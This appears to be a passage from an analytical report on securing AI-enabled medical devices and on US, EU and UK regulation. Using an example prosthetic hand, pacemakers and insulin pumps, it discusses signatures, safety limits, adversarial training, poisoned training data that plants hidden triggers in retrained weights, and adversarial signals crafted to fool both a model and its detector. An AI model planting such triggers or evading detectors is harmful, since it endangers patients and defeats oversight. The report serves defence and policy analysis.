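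Secure start-up repeats the signature check whenever the device switches on. A small program, stored in memory that cannot be rewritten, checks the main software before running it. Raso and colleagues list this among good hardware practices, along with firmware checks and tamper-resistant cases, but report no tests. The check stops altered software from running after a restart, but it doesn't stop an attack on a program that is already running, which matters for an implant that may run for years without restarting. Because the start-up program cannot be rewritten, any flaw in it is permanent.

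The example hand also needs to protect the weights from the wearer's calibration, which the manufacturer cannot sign in advance. It can do this by storing a code that it calculates from the weights and a secret key inside its chip. If someone alters the stored weights, the code no longer matches and the hand returns to its factory settings. This protects the stored weights but cannot reveal interference during calibration.

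Chips with a built-in encryption circuit can encrypt data using little power, but the encryption may not stay secure for the life of the device. Chase and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key methods now in common use, including the signatures on updates. The replacement methods may need more memory, more code and longer messages. If engineers cannot reprogram an implant without physical access, changing its cryptography would require a medical procedure, which is unlikely to happen for that reason alone. Designers of an implant meant to last 12 to 15 years therefore have to decide now whether to leave room for the replacement methods.

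Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent the mistakes behind the IPnet and TensorFlow Lite flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside its assigned memory. Most of the checks happen while the software is being built, so the device uses little extra battery power. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its engineers wrote more of their new code in such languages. This is good evidence for phones, and the languages should work the same way in medical devices.

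The larger burden of switching to a memory-safe language is rewriting and retesting code that already works, and finding an alternative to the chip company's radio software, which is written in an older language. Memory safety also doesn't fix many flaws. MONAI uses Python, which is itself memory-safe, but MONAI's worst flaws came from running instructions contained in files. WHILL's wheelchairs accepted commands without checking the sender, a flaw that could occur in any language.

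### Misleading signals

Defences for signals and models have much less evidence behind them than signatures do, and researchers have tested most of these defences on brain or heart signals.

| Defence | Tested on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical shielding | No biosignal attack in Xie's study, which proposes it | Untested for the EMG armband | Weight, space and a new hardware design |
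| Cross-checks between sensors | Heart signals with blood pressure | Over 90% accuracy in detecting altered heart signals | More sensors and false alarms |
| Ignoring unintended signals | Muscle signals from 20 people | Over 99.9% of accidental activity ignored, no attackers | Missed commands |
| Adversarial training | Brain, heart and eye-movement signals | Better resistance to the attacks tested | Computing time and sometimes accuracy |

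Shielding reduces the interference before it reaches the amplifier. Engineers can also shorten the wires, or put an amplifier beside each electrode so that the signal is already strong when it enters the wire. The electrodes have to touch the skin, so some route for interference always remains. Shielding works without knowledge of the attacker's method, and an attacker can overcome it only by using more power or moving closer, not by writing better software.

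**Cross-checks** compare two signals that come from the same process in the body. Each heartbeat changes both the electrical signal and the blood pressure, so an altered electrical signal no longer matches the pressure. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, Cai and Venkatasubramanian used this method to detect even subtle alterations with over 90% accuracy, in both healthy people and patients.

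A prosthetic hand could compare EMG with a sensor that measures how the muscle presses on the socket, since radio waves don't create that pressure. Other work in the same review found that adding this kind of signal made prosthesis control more stable, so the extra sensor might be useful even without an attack. But both sensors could pick up the same interference if they share wiring. False alarms would also be a serious problem. The Chicago arm makes 40 decisions a second, so a detector that wrongly rejected 1% of normal ones would do so 24 times a minute.

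**Rejecting uncertain commands** means the hand moves only when one movement clearly has the best score. This should help against random noise, which often leaves the scores close together. It is weaker against an attacker who knows the model and can search for a disturbance that gives the wrong movement a high score. That disturbance has to be larger, though, so it takes more power and is easier to detect.

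Eddy and colleagues used a stricter kind of rejection, in which the user snaps their fingers to switch muscle control on. The software compares each second of signal with 20 recorded snaps from the same person and takes a majority vote over a quarter of a second. A stricter threshold ignores more accidental activity but misses more real snaps. The researchers accepted missed commands because repeating a snap is less trouble than undoing an unwanted action. They tested the method against everyday movements, not attacks, in people aged 20 to 31 who were not using a prosthesis. An attacker would have to imitate the pattern of a snap, which is harder than altering a single decision. However, a prosthesis wearer would probably find it tiresome to repeat a signal before every grip.

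A prosthetic hand that rejects uncertain commands will stop responding if interference makes every command uncertain. An attacker who can no longer make the hand open can therefore still make it unusable, without any knowledge of the model.

**Adversarial training** adds misleading inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to a model's training data. Wu and colleagues review work in which Hussein and colleagues used it for seizure detection on two public sets of brain recordings, improving both accuracy and resistance to attack. Karim and colleagues found better resistance on a collection that included heart and eye-movement recordings. *SAFE* (2026) lists newer work on brain signals, including a method by Chen and colleagues that improved accuracy on both normal and altered signals.

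However, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with this training lost about 10% of its accuracy on normal inputs and gradually failed as the attacks grew stronger. The gains on seizure data may arise partly because patients' recordings are scarce and the altered examples act as extra data. According to Wu and colleagues, the training takes 3 to 30 times as much computing. A manufacturer can do this once, but if calibration on a phone also used altered examples, it could take up to five minutes instead of ten seconds. Leaving them out of calibration might weaken the protection.

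None of the six defence studies that Wu and colleagues listed used muscle signals, so how well these defences would protect a prosthetic hand is mostly a guess. Wu and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with detection, because a resistant model forces the attacker to use larger changes, which a detector can find more easily. They warn that an attacker who knows about the detector can design a signal that fools both the model and the detector.

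### Protecting the model during training and calibration

The April 2026 paper by Chase and colleagues at MITRE has a section on AI, which draws on published work and on interviews with device makers, health care organisations, consultants and security companies. It makes four recommendations:

- Protect everything the model learns from, including the data, labels, code and parameters, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
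- Add guardrails, which watch for unexpected inputs or behaviour, and have both automated tests and human experts try to defeat them.
- Include the AI parts in the ordinary security programme, with threat modelling, checks wherever data cross from one party's system to another's, and no more access for any part than it needs.
- Analyse risk and liability before buying an AI component from somebody else.

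These recommendations are sensible but general, and Chase and colleagues acknowledge that detailed guidance on securing AI is rarely specific to health care. Some of the advice concerns large language models, which few medical devices use. They also describe AI as unpredictable because the same input can give different outputs, which is true of many language models. The small network in the example hand, however, always gives the same answer to the same signal. But nobody can foresee its answer to every possible signal, and repeating tests with the same recordings won't show how it responds to others.

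Their distinction between locked and adaptive models is more useful for the hand. A locked model stops learning before release, so engineers can give it a version number and test it against a fixed dataset. An adaptive model keeps learning in use, which personalises it faster but may skip those tests and lets an attacker feed it poisoned data. The example hand has locked early layers and a last layer that changes at every calibration. It could test each change by keeping a few trusted recordings from a fitting at the clinic and accepting new weights only if they still classify those recordings correctly. This would catch a swap of "open" and "close" but miss a subtler change, and it might reject a legitimate calibration after the wearer's muscles had changed.

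### A limit that ignores the model

All the defences above try to keep bad commands from arising. An independent safety limit assumes that some will get through. It is a small piece of software, preferably on its own chip, between the controller and the motor. In its simplest form it replaces the requested force $u$ with

$$u_{\text{final}} = \min(u,\; u_{\max})$$

so the motor never exceeds $u_{\max}$, whatever the model produced. Engineers can check a rule like this for every possible input, which they cannot do for a neural network.

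A safety limit has to be independent as well as simple. WHILL's wheelchairs had speed restrictions, but anyone who connected by Bluetooth could override them. If an attacker who controls the radio or the main software can change the limit, it protects only against accidents. The component that enforces the limit should therefore accept no settings by radio, and should measure the motor's current itself instead of relying on the main controller's report.

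Suppose the example hand can grip with 100 newtons, but a separate chip allows only 40 unless the wearer presses a button on the socket. The chip also limits the hand's speed. The table shows what happens if an attacker controls everything else.

| False command | What the limit does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close at full force on a child's fingers | Stops the force at 40 newtons | Pain, but less risk of serious injury |
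| Close as fast as possible | Slows the fingers | More time for the wearer to react |
| Open while holding a pan of boiling water | Nothing, because opening is normal | The pan falls |
| Stay closed around the handle of a bus | Nothing, because the force is normal | The wearer cannot let go |

The limit cannot prevent the last two cases because the same movements are right at other times. A rule against opening while holding something would also stop the wearer from putting the pan down. A mechanical release that the other hand can reach would help with the bus handle, but nothing on the hand itself would keep the pan from falling. The limit would also inconvenience anyone who regularly needs a strong grip, because they would have to press the button each time.

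A cap on each insulin dose stops a pump from delivering one very large dose but not ten permitted ones in a row, so the pump also needs a cap on the total over several hours. Even with both caps, a dose that suits a large meal can be dangerous for somebody who hasn't eaten, and a limit that doesn't take meals into account cannot distinguish the two cases.

### A simulated heart

More elaborate limits take account of the state of the body. *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) describes a defence against an attacker who has stolen valid login details and sends a pacemaker a properly signed but harmful command. A neural network restores distorted heart recordings, and a control barrier function, a rule from control theory that keeps a system inside a safe region, limits the pacing.

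The study was a simulation, run in Google's online programming service on 100 two-second pieces of four public heart recordings, with no implant, patient or live attack. The researchers imitated the distortions with added noise, a missing third of a second, and a ripple. These lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to between 32% and 52%, and restoring the signal raised it to between 91.5% and 94.1%. In a separate test on recordings that were not in its training data, the network did worst on the one with a paced rhythm, the kind pacemaker patients have.

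Restoration did nothing against the signed command, because the command was not part of the signal. The second layer reduced an order to pace at 300 beats a minute to 140. In general, a barrier function lets the heart rate approach its limit but requires it to rise more slowly as it gets closer. In this study the rule was

$$0.8\,(u-75) \;\le\; 0.8\,(x-75) + 0.8\,(140-x)$$

where $u$ is the commanded rate, $x$ is the current heart rate and 75 is the resting rate. Since all three constants are 0.8, $x$ cancels out and leaves $u \le 140$. The filter therefore gives the same result as the one-line limit above, and the experiment does not show what a barrier function adds.

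The rule also has no lower bound. An attacker's order to pace at 20 beats per minute would pass the filter, although it could kill a patient who depends on the pacemaker. An order to pace at 140 all night would also pass. Ohemeng and Sheldon's statement that physical harm from the actuator "remains mathematically impossible" is therefore wrong even for their model of an attacker. A lower bound would block the first order but not the second.

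They report that each run of the whole system uses 7.2 millijoules. Running it once for every two-second recording would take 3.6 milliwatts, more than a hundred times the average power of the hypothetical implant above. They also say in one place that the filter switches on once the classifier detects an anomaly, and in another that it works at every step. If it did wait for the classifier, it would not be independent of the learned part. Limiting signed commands is a sound idea, but for an implant the one-line version uses less energy and is easier to check.

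### Containing a flaw in a shared component

The principle of assuming failure also applies to code that a manufacturer takes from elsewhere. Isolation means running this code on a separate chip, or in a part of memory from which it cannot reach anything else. If the example hand's Bluetooth chip passes only checked messages to the motor controller, the malformed message that freezes the chip still cuts off the phone, but the wearer can put down the pan. The flaw has the same severity score but is much less likely to cause injury. Isolation requires space, power and a carefully written set of permitted messages, and it fails if that set includes a command that can cause harm.

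Manufacturers can also leave out functions that a device doesn't use. The example hand's model needs only a few mathematical operations, so its runtime can omit the code for the rest, along with the code for loading files from a phone. Chase and colleagues recommend trimmed-down operating systems for the cloud parts of devices for the same reason. This defence takes less effort than most, because manufacturers don't have to fix code they have removed. They do have to find out what the device uses and keep the trimmed version up to date when the original project changes.

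Staged updates limit the damage from a bad repair. The manufacturer sends the update to a small group first and continues only if nothing goes wrong, which also limits a malicious update that carries a valid signature. The size of the group determines which faults it can reveal:

| Share of hands with the fault | Chance that at least one of 20 hands shows it | Chance for 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
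| 1 in 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% |

Releasing an update in stages suits phones with millions of users better than it suits specialised devices. If only 2,000 prosthetic hands of one model are in use, a rare fault may appear only after nearly everyone has the update. A trial on a thousand pacemakers would have had about a 3% chance of revealing the 1-in-33,000 failure that worried doctors in 2017. Devices still waiting for the update also remain vulnerable, and attackers can use the released version to find the flaw.

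Deliberate diversity in hardware and software reduces the chance that one flaw stops everything at once. It makes more sense inside one device, between the parts that need to back each other up, than across a product line, where using several radio chips would multiply the work of testing and repair. If the main controller and the safety limit run on different chips with different software, a flaw in one probably won't disable the other. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, so separately written programs can still share flaws. In a well-known 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

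For shared services, the equivalent defence is a device that keeps working offline. Chase and colleagues recommend storing what a device needs locally so that it can run without the cloud, and keeping backups in several places. Myo Plus already does its processing in the arm. The example hand could also return to the old two-muscle rule if its model fails a check, leaving the wearer with a slower, clumsier hand that still works. Its designers would have to protect that mode as carefully as the normal one, since an attacker who can trigger the fallback could force the wearer to depend on it.

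## What regulators require

Until 2023, no US law specifically required medical device manufacturers to prepare for security flaws. The FDA had general powers over device safety and had published recommendations on the security of connected devices since 2005, but manufacturers did not have to follow the recommendations. Congress created a requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. The section took effect on 29 March 2023.

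### Section 524B

The section applies to anyone who asks the FDA for permission to sell a "cyber device". Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, this is a device that contains software the applicant installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The applicant must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
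- use development processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, and supply updates
- give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software
- meet any further security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation

The law requires manufacturers to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It does not set a number of days for either. The FDA expects the length of the cycle to depend mainly on risk, so a connected thermometer could wait longer for fixes than a surgical robot.

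The law's scope depends on the phrase "ability to connect to the internet", which the FDA's guidance for applicants, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets broadly. The guidance includes Bluetooth, the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer, and a USB or serial port, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online. The example hand's Bluetooth chip would therefore make it a cyber device, and its service port alone might be enough. The broad interpretation makes technical sense because an attacker on the internet can reach a Bluetooth device through its owner's phone. A court could interpret the phrase more narrowly, but an applicant would have to fight that case while waiting to sell the product.

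According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency generally did not plan to turn applications away solely for missing section 524B information before October 2023. It can now refuse permission to sell a device, and a company that fails to meet the requirements for secure processes and updates commits a prohibited act.

The government can also use the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from companies that made false claims for federal payment. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns device makers about this liability risk. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case over security weaknesses in its machines, with no finding that it was liable. Three years earlier, the FDA had warned laboratories about a vulnerability in Illumina's sequencers.

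### What the FDA asks applicants to show

The FDA issued the current version of its premarket guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the version of 27 June 2025, which had added the chapter on section 524B. The 2026 revision mostly updates references to reflect a new US rule on manufacturers' quality systems, which is based on the international standard ISO 13485 and took effect on 2 February 2026. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) found no new technical requirements in the revision, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used a procedure meant for minor changes.

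FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes stricter requirements that many existing systems cannot meet. That description fits the 2022 law better than the 2026 revision. In September 2026, the FDA's cybersecurity page still listed the June 2025 version of the guidance.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and an applicant can meet the law in another way. The agency recommends a threat model that assumes a hostile network, a security risk assessment separate from the usual safety assessment, and tests that include attempts to break in. It also asks manufacturers to consider adding their own protection to a common wireless link such as Bluetooth, in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth.

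The FDA wants applicants to assess how easily somebody could exploit a flaw, not the probability of an attack, which it considers impossible to calculate from past data. This suits deliberate attackers, who don't strike at random. It also explains part of the disagreement over the St. Jude pacemakers, where sceptical doctors judged the chance of an attack and the FDA judged the vulnerabilities. But deciding whether a patient should accept an update that could disable the pacemaker also requires at least a rough estimate of how often attacks would happen.

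At a meeting in December 2025, FDA staff said that applications often have inadequate threat models, incomplete risk assessments, missing or outdated software bills of materials (SBOMs), weak penetration testing, and too little detail about the security design (Health-ISAC, 2025).

Espinosa's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* gives numbers for similar complaints. His company, Blue Goat Cyber, helps manufacturers with FDA applications and reviewed more than 30 letters in which the agency asked the company's clients for more information.

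| Subject | Share of letters | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 90% | No support status or end-of-support date for each component |
| Security controls | 70% | An encryption method named without its details |
| Information for users | 70% | No explanation of how to get genuine updates |
| Testing | 70% | An automated scan offered in place of an attempted break-in |
| Risk assessment | 60% | Effects on the system described, but not harm to the patient |
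| Threat model | 40% | Updates, suppliers or the hospital network left out |

These percentages come only from applicants whose paperwork raised questions, all of them clients of one company that sells help with such problems, so they do not describe all applications. Still, the complaints match the problems FDA staff named, except that Espinosa found SBOMs incomplete more often than missing. One letter concerned components that had been unsupported for ten and sixteen years, the kind of problem an SBOM should reveal.

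The law requires manufacturers to give the software bill of materials (SBOM) to the FDA, but not to users. The FDA recommends that users get it too, and a hospital can ensure it gets one by requiring it in the purchase contract. A person who buys a prosthetic hand rarely negotiates a contract and is unlikely to have a program that can search an SBOM.

### Flaws found after sale

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sorts flaws by their risk to patients. The manufacturer judges this risk by how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly it could hurt a patient. The risk is controlled if existing safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level, and otherwise uncontrolled. Updates for controlled risks count as routine improvements, which manufacturers generally don't have to report. An uncontrolled risk needs remediation, which can be a repair or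 clear instructions that let users protect themselves.

Manufacturers normally have to report a correction made to reduce a health risk. Arnold & Porter gives the deadline as ten working days. The table shows how these rules apply to three flaws in the example hand.

| Flaw | Likely category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model runtime that only a signed update could trigger | Controlled | Repair in the next regular update, usually without a report |
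| A radio message from a stranger that opens the hand | Uncontrolled | Prompt remediation, and normally a report |
| A cloud fault that reveals wearers' movement data | Outside the FDA's definition of patient harm | The repair counts as an improvement, though privacy law may apply |

The FDA counts only physical injury or damage to health as patient harm, so a leak of all of a company's user data could rank below a fault that causes a minor bruise. This is reasonable for an agency that regulates safety, but it means the rules on device security do little to protect the private information a prosthesis can reveal.

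The guidance also exempts a manufacturer from reporting an uncontrolled risk if it knows of no serious injury or death, informs customers and offers interim protection within 30 days, distributes a repair within 60 days, and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. WHILL made its first changes to its wheelchairs by 29 December 2025 but did not release the firmware that turned off the vulnerable radio until 84 days later. Even this temporary repair would have missed the 60-day limit, but WHILL did not need the exemption because it treated the repair as a recall.

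### Recalls

Under US law, a recall can involve correcting a product as well as removing it, so an update that owners install at home can count as a recall. The manufacturer usually starts the recall, and the FDA then assigns it a class. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, as with WHILL's Model F. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm.

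A recall can begin before a repair exists. In *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, Yesil (2026) reports a Class II recall in November 2026 of Intelerad Medical Systems software that hospitals use for medical images. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete scans, and lock out other users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed a repair. Yesil does not give the number of hospitals involved or mention any attacks.

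That advice was practical for hospitals, which have staff to restrict access. Patients at home depend more on the repair itself, and the St. Jude update showed that a recall does not guarantee they get it.

The FDA can also advise people to stop using a device. In July 2015 it did so for Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, after researchers showed that an attacker could reach the pump through a hospital's network, according to Black Duck's *The IoT Within Us*. A hospital can switch to another pump in a few weeks, but removing an implant requires surgery, which is why the FDA told patients with vulnerable heart implants to keep them.

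### What US rules add for AI

The 2026 guidance contains little about AI. It applies the same general security objectives to AI devices as to others, such as checking who sends a command and being able to install updates quickly. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, goes further by naming threats to the model, including data poisoning, evasion and theft. Because a draft only proposes recommendations, manufacturers have even less obligation to follow it than they would final guidance.

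FDA reviewers have nevertheless started asking about these threats. In some of the letters Espinosa examined, they criticised threat models for omitting AI-specific dangers such as data poisoning. For a company with an application under review, these questions matter more than the draft's status, because leaving one unanswered can delay the product.

Manufacturers can also use AAMI CR515:2025, a consensus report on AI security from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. The FDA recognised it in 2026, so applicants can cite it as a basis for their work but are not required to follow it. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI also creates no requirements, and it is barely relevant to a prosthetic hand that only chooses between movements.

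The FDA's general guidance has a weakness in how it treats retraining. When a manufacturer needs permission to change a cyber device, the FDA asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect security. One of its examples is an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections the same. Retraining a neural network fits this description exactly, because it changes only the weights. But if somebody poisoned the new training data, those weights could contain a hidden trigger.

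The shorter documentation would not reveal the trigger. It includes the SBOM, any changes to the vulnerability plan, and a statement about critical vulnerabilities, all of which could be the same as before. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but nobody would know about a successful hidden trigger. For learned models, it would make sense to treat new training data as a security change and ask where the data came from and who could alter them.

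US law also lets the FDA approve planned changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer describes which parts of the model may change, how it will test each new version, and what results the new version must achieve. This is useful for a prosthetic hand that improves with more recordings. The required tests could catch an attack that lowers ordinary accuracy, but they would miss a trigger that leaves it unchanged, unless the plan includes tests designed to find one.

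### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes security among its general safety requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security. They must protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended, and state what security measures the surrounding computers and networks need. Unlike section 524B, the regulation does not explicitly require manufacturers to supply an SBOM or release updates on a regular cycle. Independent organisations called notified bodies check the riskier devices before sale, while manufacturers of most low-risk devices declare compliance themselves.

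Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. These duties are binding, whereas the FDA's AI-specific advice is voluntary. But the article sets no test or minimum score, so its effect will depend on technical standards and how strictly notified bodies apply them.

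An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately. That list could cover a few medical systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first.

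Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply to the example hand. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the product rules only if the device needs an independent check before sale. Automated insulin pumps and brain implants need this check, but manufacturers usually put myoelectric hands and powered wheelchairs in the lowest EU risk class, which doesn't require it. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore cover the devices that could most easily kill, but leave out many of the assistive devices most likely to contain a learned model today.

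The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of connected products, excludes devices covered by the Medical Device Regulation. Its main duties, which start on 11 December 2027, include handling vulnerabilities and providing security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers covered by the act have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Medical device makers must instead report serious incidents under the medical rules, usually within 15 days, but those rules concern harm to health, not attacks as such.

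The exclusion doesn't cover components sold separately. A company that sells the example hand's Bluetooth chip in the EU must therefore maintain the chip's security under the Cyber Resilience Act, although the hand's manufacturer falls under the medical rules. This could help wearers because the chip company would have to provide security fixes, but the hand's manufacturer would still have to add them to its firmware.

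The table shows how the main rules apply to four products. The AI Act column refers to its rules for products, from August 2028.

| Product | US section 524B | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example hand | Only if the manufacturer has to apply to the FDA | Probably not | No |
| A new insulin pump with a learned dosing model | Yes | Yes | No |
| An insulin pump sold since 2015 and never changed | No | No | No |
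| A muscle-sensing armband for controlling games | No | No | Yes |

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the medical device rules to make manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which would close much of the gap in reporting. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, would no longer apply to them directly. Supporters of this move want manufacturers to deal with one set of rules instead of two. The effect on security would depend on whether the Commission then wrote equivalent protections against poisoning and misleading inputs into the medical device rules.

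### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which derive from older EU law and have no detailed security requirements. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Since April 2024 a separate UK law has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected consumer products and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. That law exempts medical devices, so its password rule covers a smart doorbell but not an insulin pump. The regulator can still act against an unsafe pump under its general powers, and it has said it plans security requirements for medical software.

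### Devices that came before the rules

Section 524B does not apply to applications that the FDA received before 29 March 2023. Under the same law, the FDA keeps its general authority, including over the security of devices authorised earlier, so it can still issue warnings about an old device or classify its recall. But it can't use section 524B to demand a software bill of materials or regular updates from a manufacturer that leaves the product unchanged.

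A manufacturer that changes an old device enough to need new permission has to comply with section 524B. Routine security repairs usually don't need new permission, but new connections and changes to encryption or authentication may. Improving an old device's security could therefore require full compliance, which could discourage voluntary improvements. The requirement also prevents a company from adding a radio to a 2015 design under 2015 rules.

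Hospitals can protect old equipment by putting it on a separate part of the network and planning its replacement, as Phil Englert of Health-ISAC recommends in the FedTech article. Neither option helps someone with an old implant, and replacing a prosthesis may depend on an insurer.

Section 524B also doesn't cover some new devices because their manufacturers don't have to apply for premarket review. US rules exempt ordinary components of artificial limbs, for example. Ottobock went through clearance for its pattern-recognition controllers, so two parts of one prosthetic arm can fall under different rules. The FDA's security recommendations also apply to exempt devices, but if a manufacturer ignores them, the agency has no application to refuse.

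### Assistive products that are not medical devices

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer sells it for. A person with paralysis might control lights and doors with an ordinary smart speaker, or operate a computer with a gaming armband. A security failure in the speaker could leave that person unable to open the front door, even though no medical regulator has examined it.

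For ordinary connected products such as smart speakers, general consumer laws in Europe and the UK offer more than the medical rules do, because they set basic requirements. The US has no equivalent federal law for consumer products in general, but its Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security, usually after something has gone wrong. Treating every smart speaker as a medical device would be a poor solution because it would make useful products more expensive and slower to improve.

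### Patient-built systems

The duties in section 524B apply only to people who submit an application to the FDA, so they don't cover someone who builds an insulin dosing system for their own use. The law is less clear for volunteers who publish free code, because the FDA could argue that they are distributing a device. The agency has warned users about unauthorised combinations instead of pursuing the volunteers.

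The non-profit organisation Tidepool turned one of these patient-built systems, Loop, into a product that the FDA cleared in January 2023. Tidepool therefore has to handle complaints about the software and repair it. This is a good model for a popular project, but the process took Tidepool several years, and a small group of volunteers could hardly afford it.

Under the 2026 guidance, manufacturers should not use security controls with the intention of keeping users from their own device data. This provision protects a patient's access to glucose readings but doesn't mention sending commands to the pump, which a home-built system also needs to do.

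### An unpaid maintainer

US and EU law both make the company that sells a product responsible for the open-source code in it. If the example hand uses a small library maintained by one volunteer, and the volunteer stops working on it, the company is still responsible for that library. Section 524B gives the volunteer no duties, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes people who develop free software outside a commercial activity. Under the Act, organisations that support commercially used open-source projects have lighter duties than manufacturers.

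This is fair because the manufacturer, unlike the volunteer, earns money from the hand, and workable because the manufacturer has the source code and can repair it. The FDA asks applicants to state whether each component is still supported and to plan for replacing it. For closed-source components, it suggests arrangements such as depositing a copy of the source code with an independent party. That could have helped the manufacturers that still used IPnet after its vendor stopped supporting it.

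However, these rules don't give the volunteer any money or help. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that find a flaw in a component to report it to the maintainer and share any repair they have made. Medical device makers are exempt from the act, so a prosthesis company could quietly repair its own copy of a library and leave the flaw in every other product that uses it. Extending only the duty to report flaws and share repairs to medical devices would be a small burden on manufacturers, since they would already have done the repair.

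### A manufacturer that disappears

All these rules assume that the company responsible for a device still exists. Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. The company stopped selling it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when more than 350 people had one. Users had trouble getting repairs and replacement parts. Nobody attacked the implants, but a security flaw would have gone unrepaired too.

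The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users when support will end and plan how to transfer the remaining risk to them. It also wants manufacturers to consider whether users can manage that risk, since they may be patients. This works when hospital equipment is retired as planned, but a bankrupt company may give no notice, and patients cannot write firmware for their implants.

Code signing makes devices harder to repair once their manufacturer is gone, because a device that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer will reject a fix from a university, a rival company or a group of users. Regulators could require the makers of implants and expensive prostheses to deposit the source code and signing key with an independent organisation, which would release them only if support ended. Attackers would probably target the deposited keys, so the organisation would have to store them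 offline and divide each one between several people. Somebody would also have to pay for the repairs and accept legal responsibility for them, and neither section 524B nor the EU rules assign these duties to anyone.
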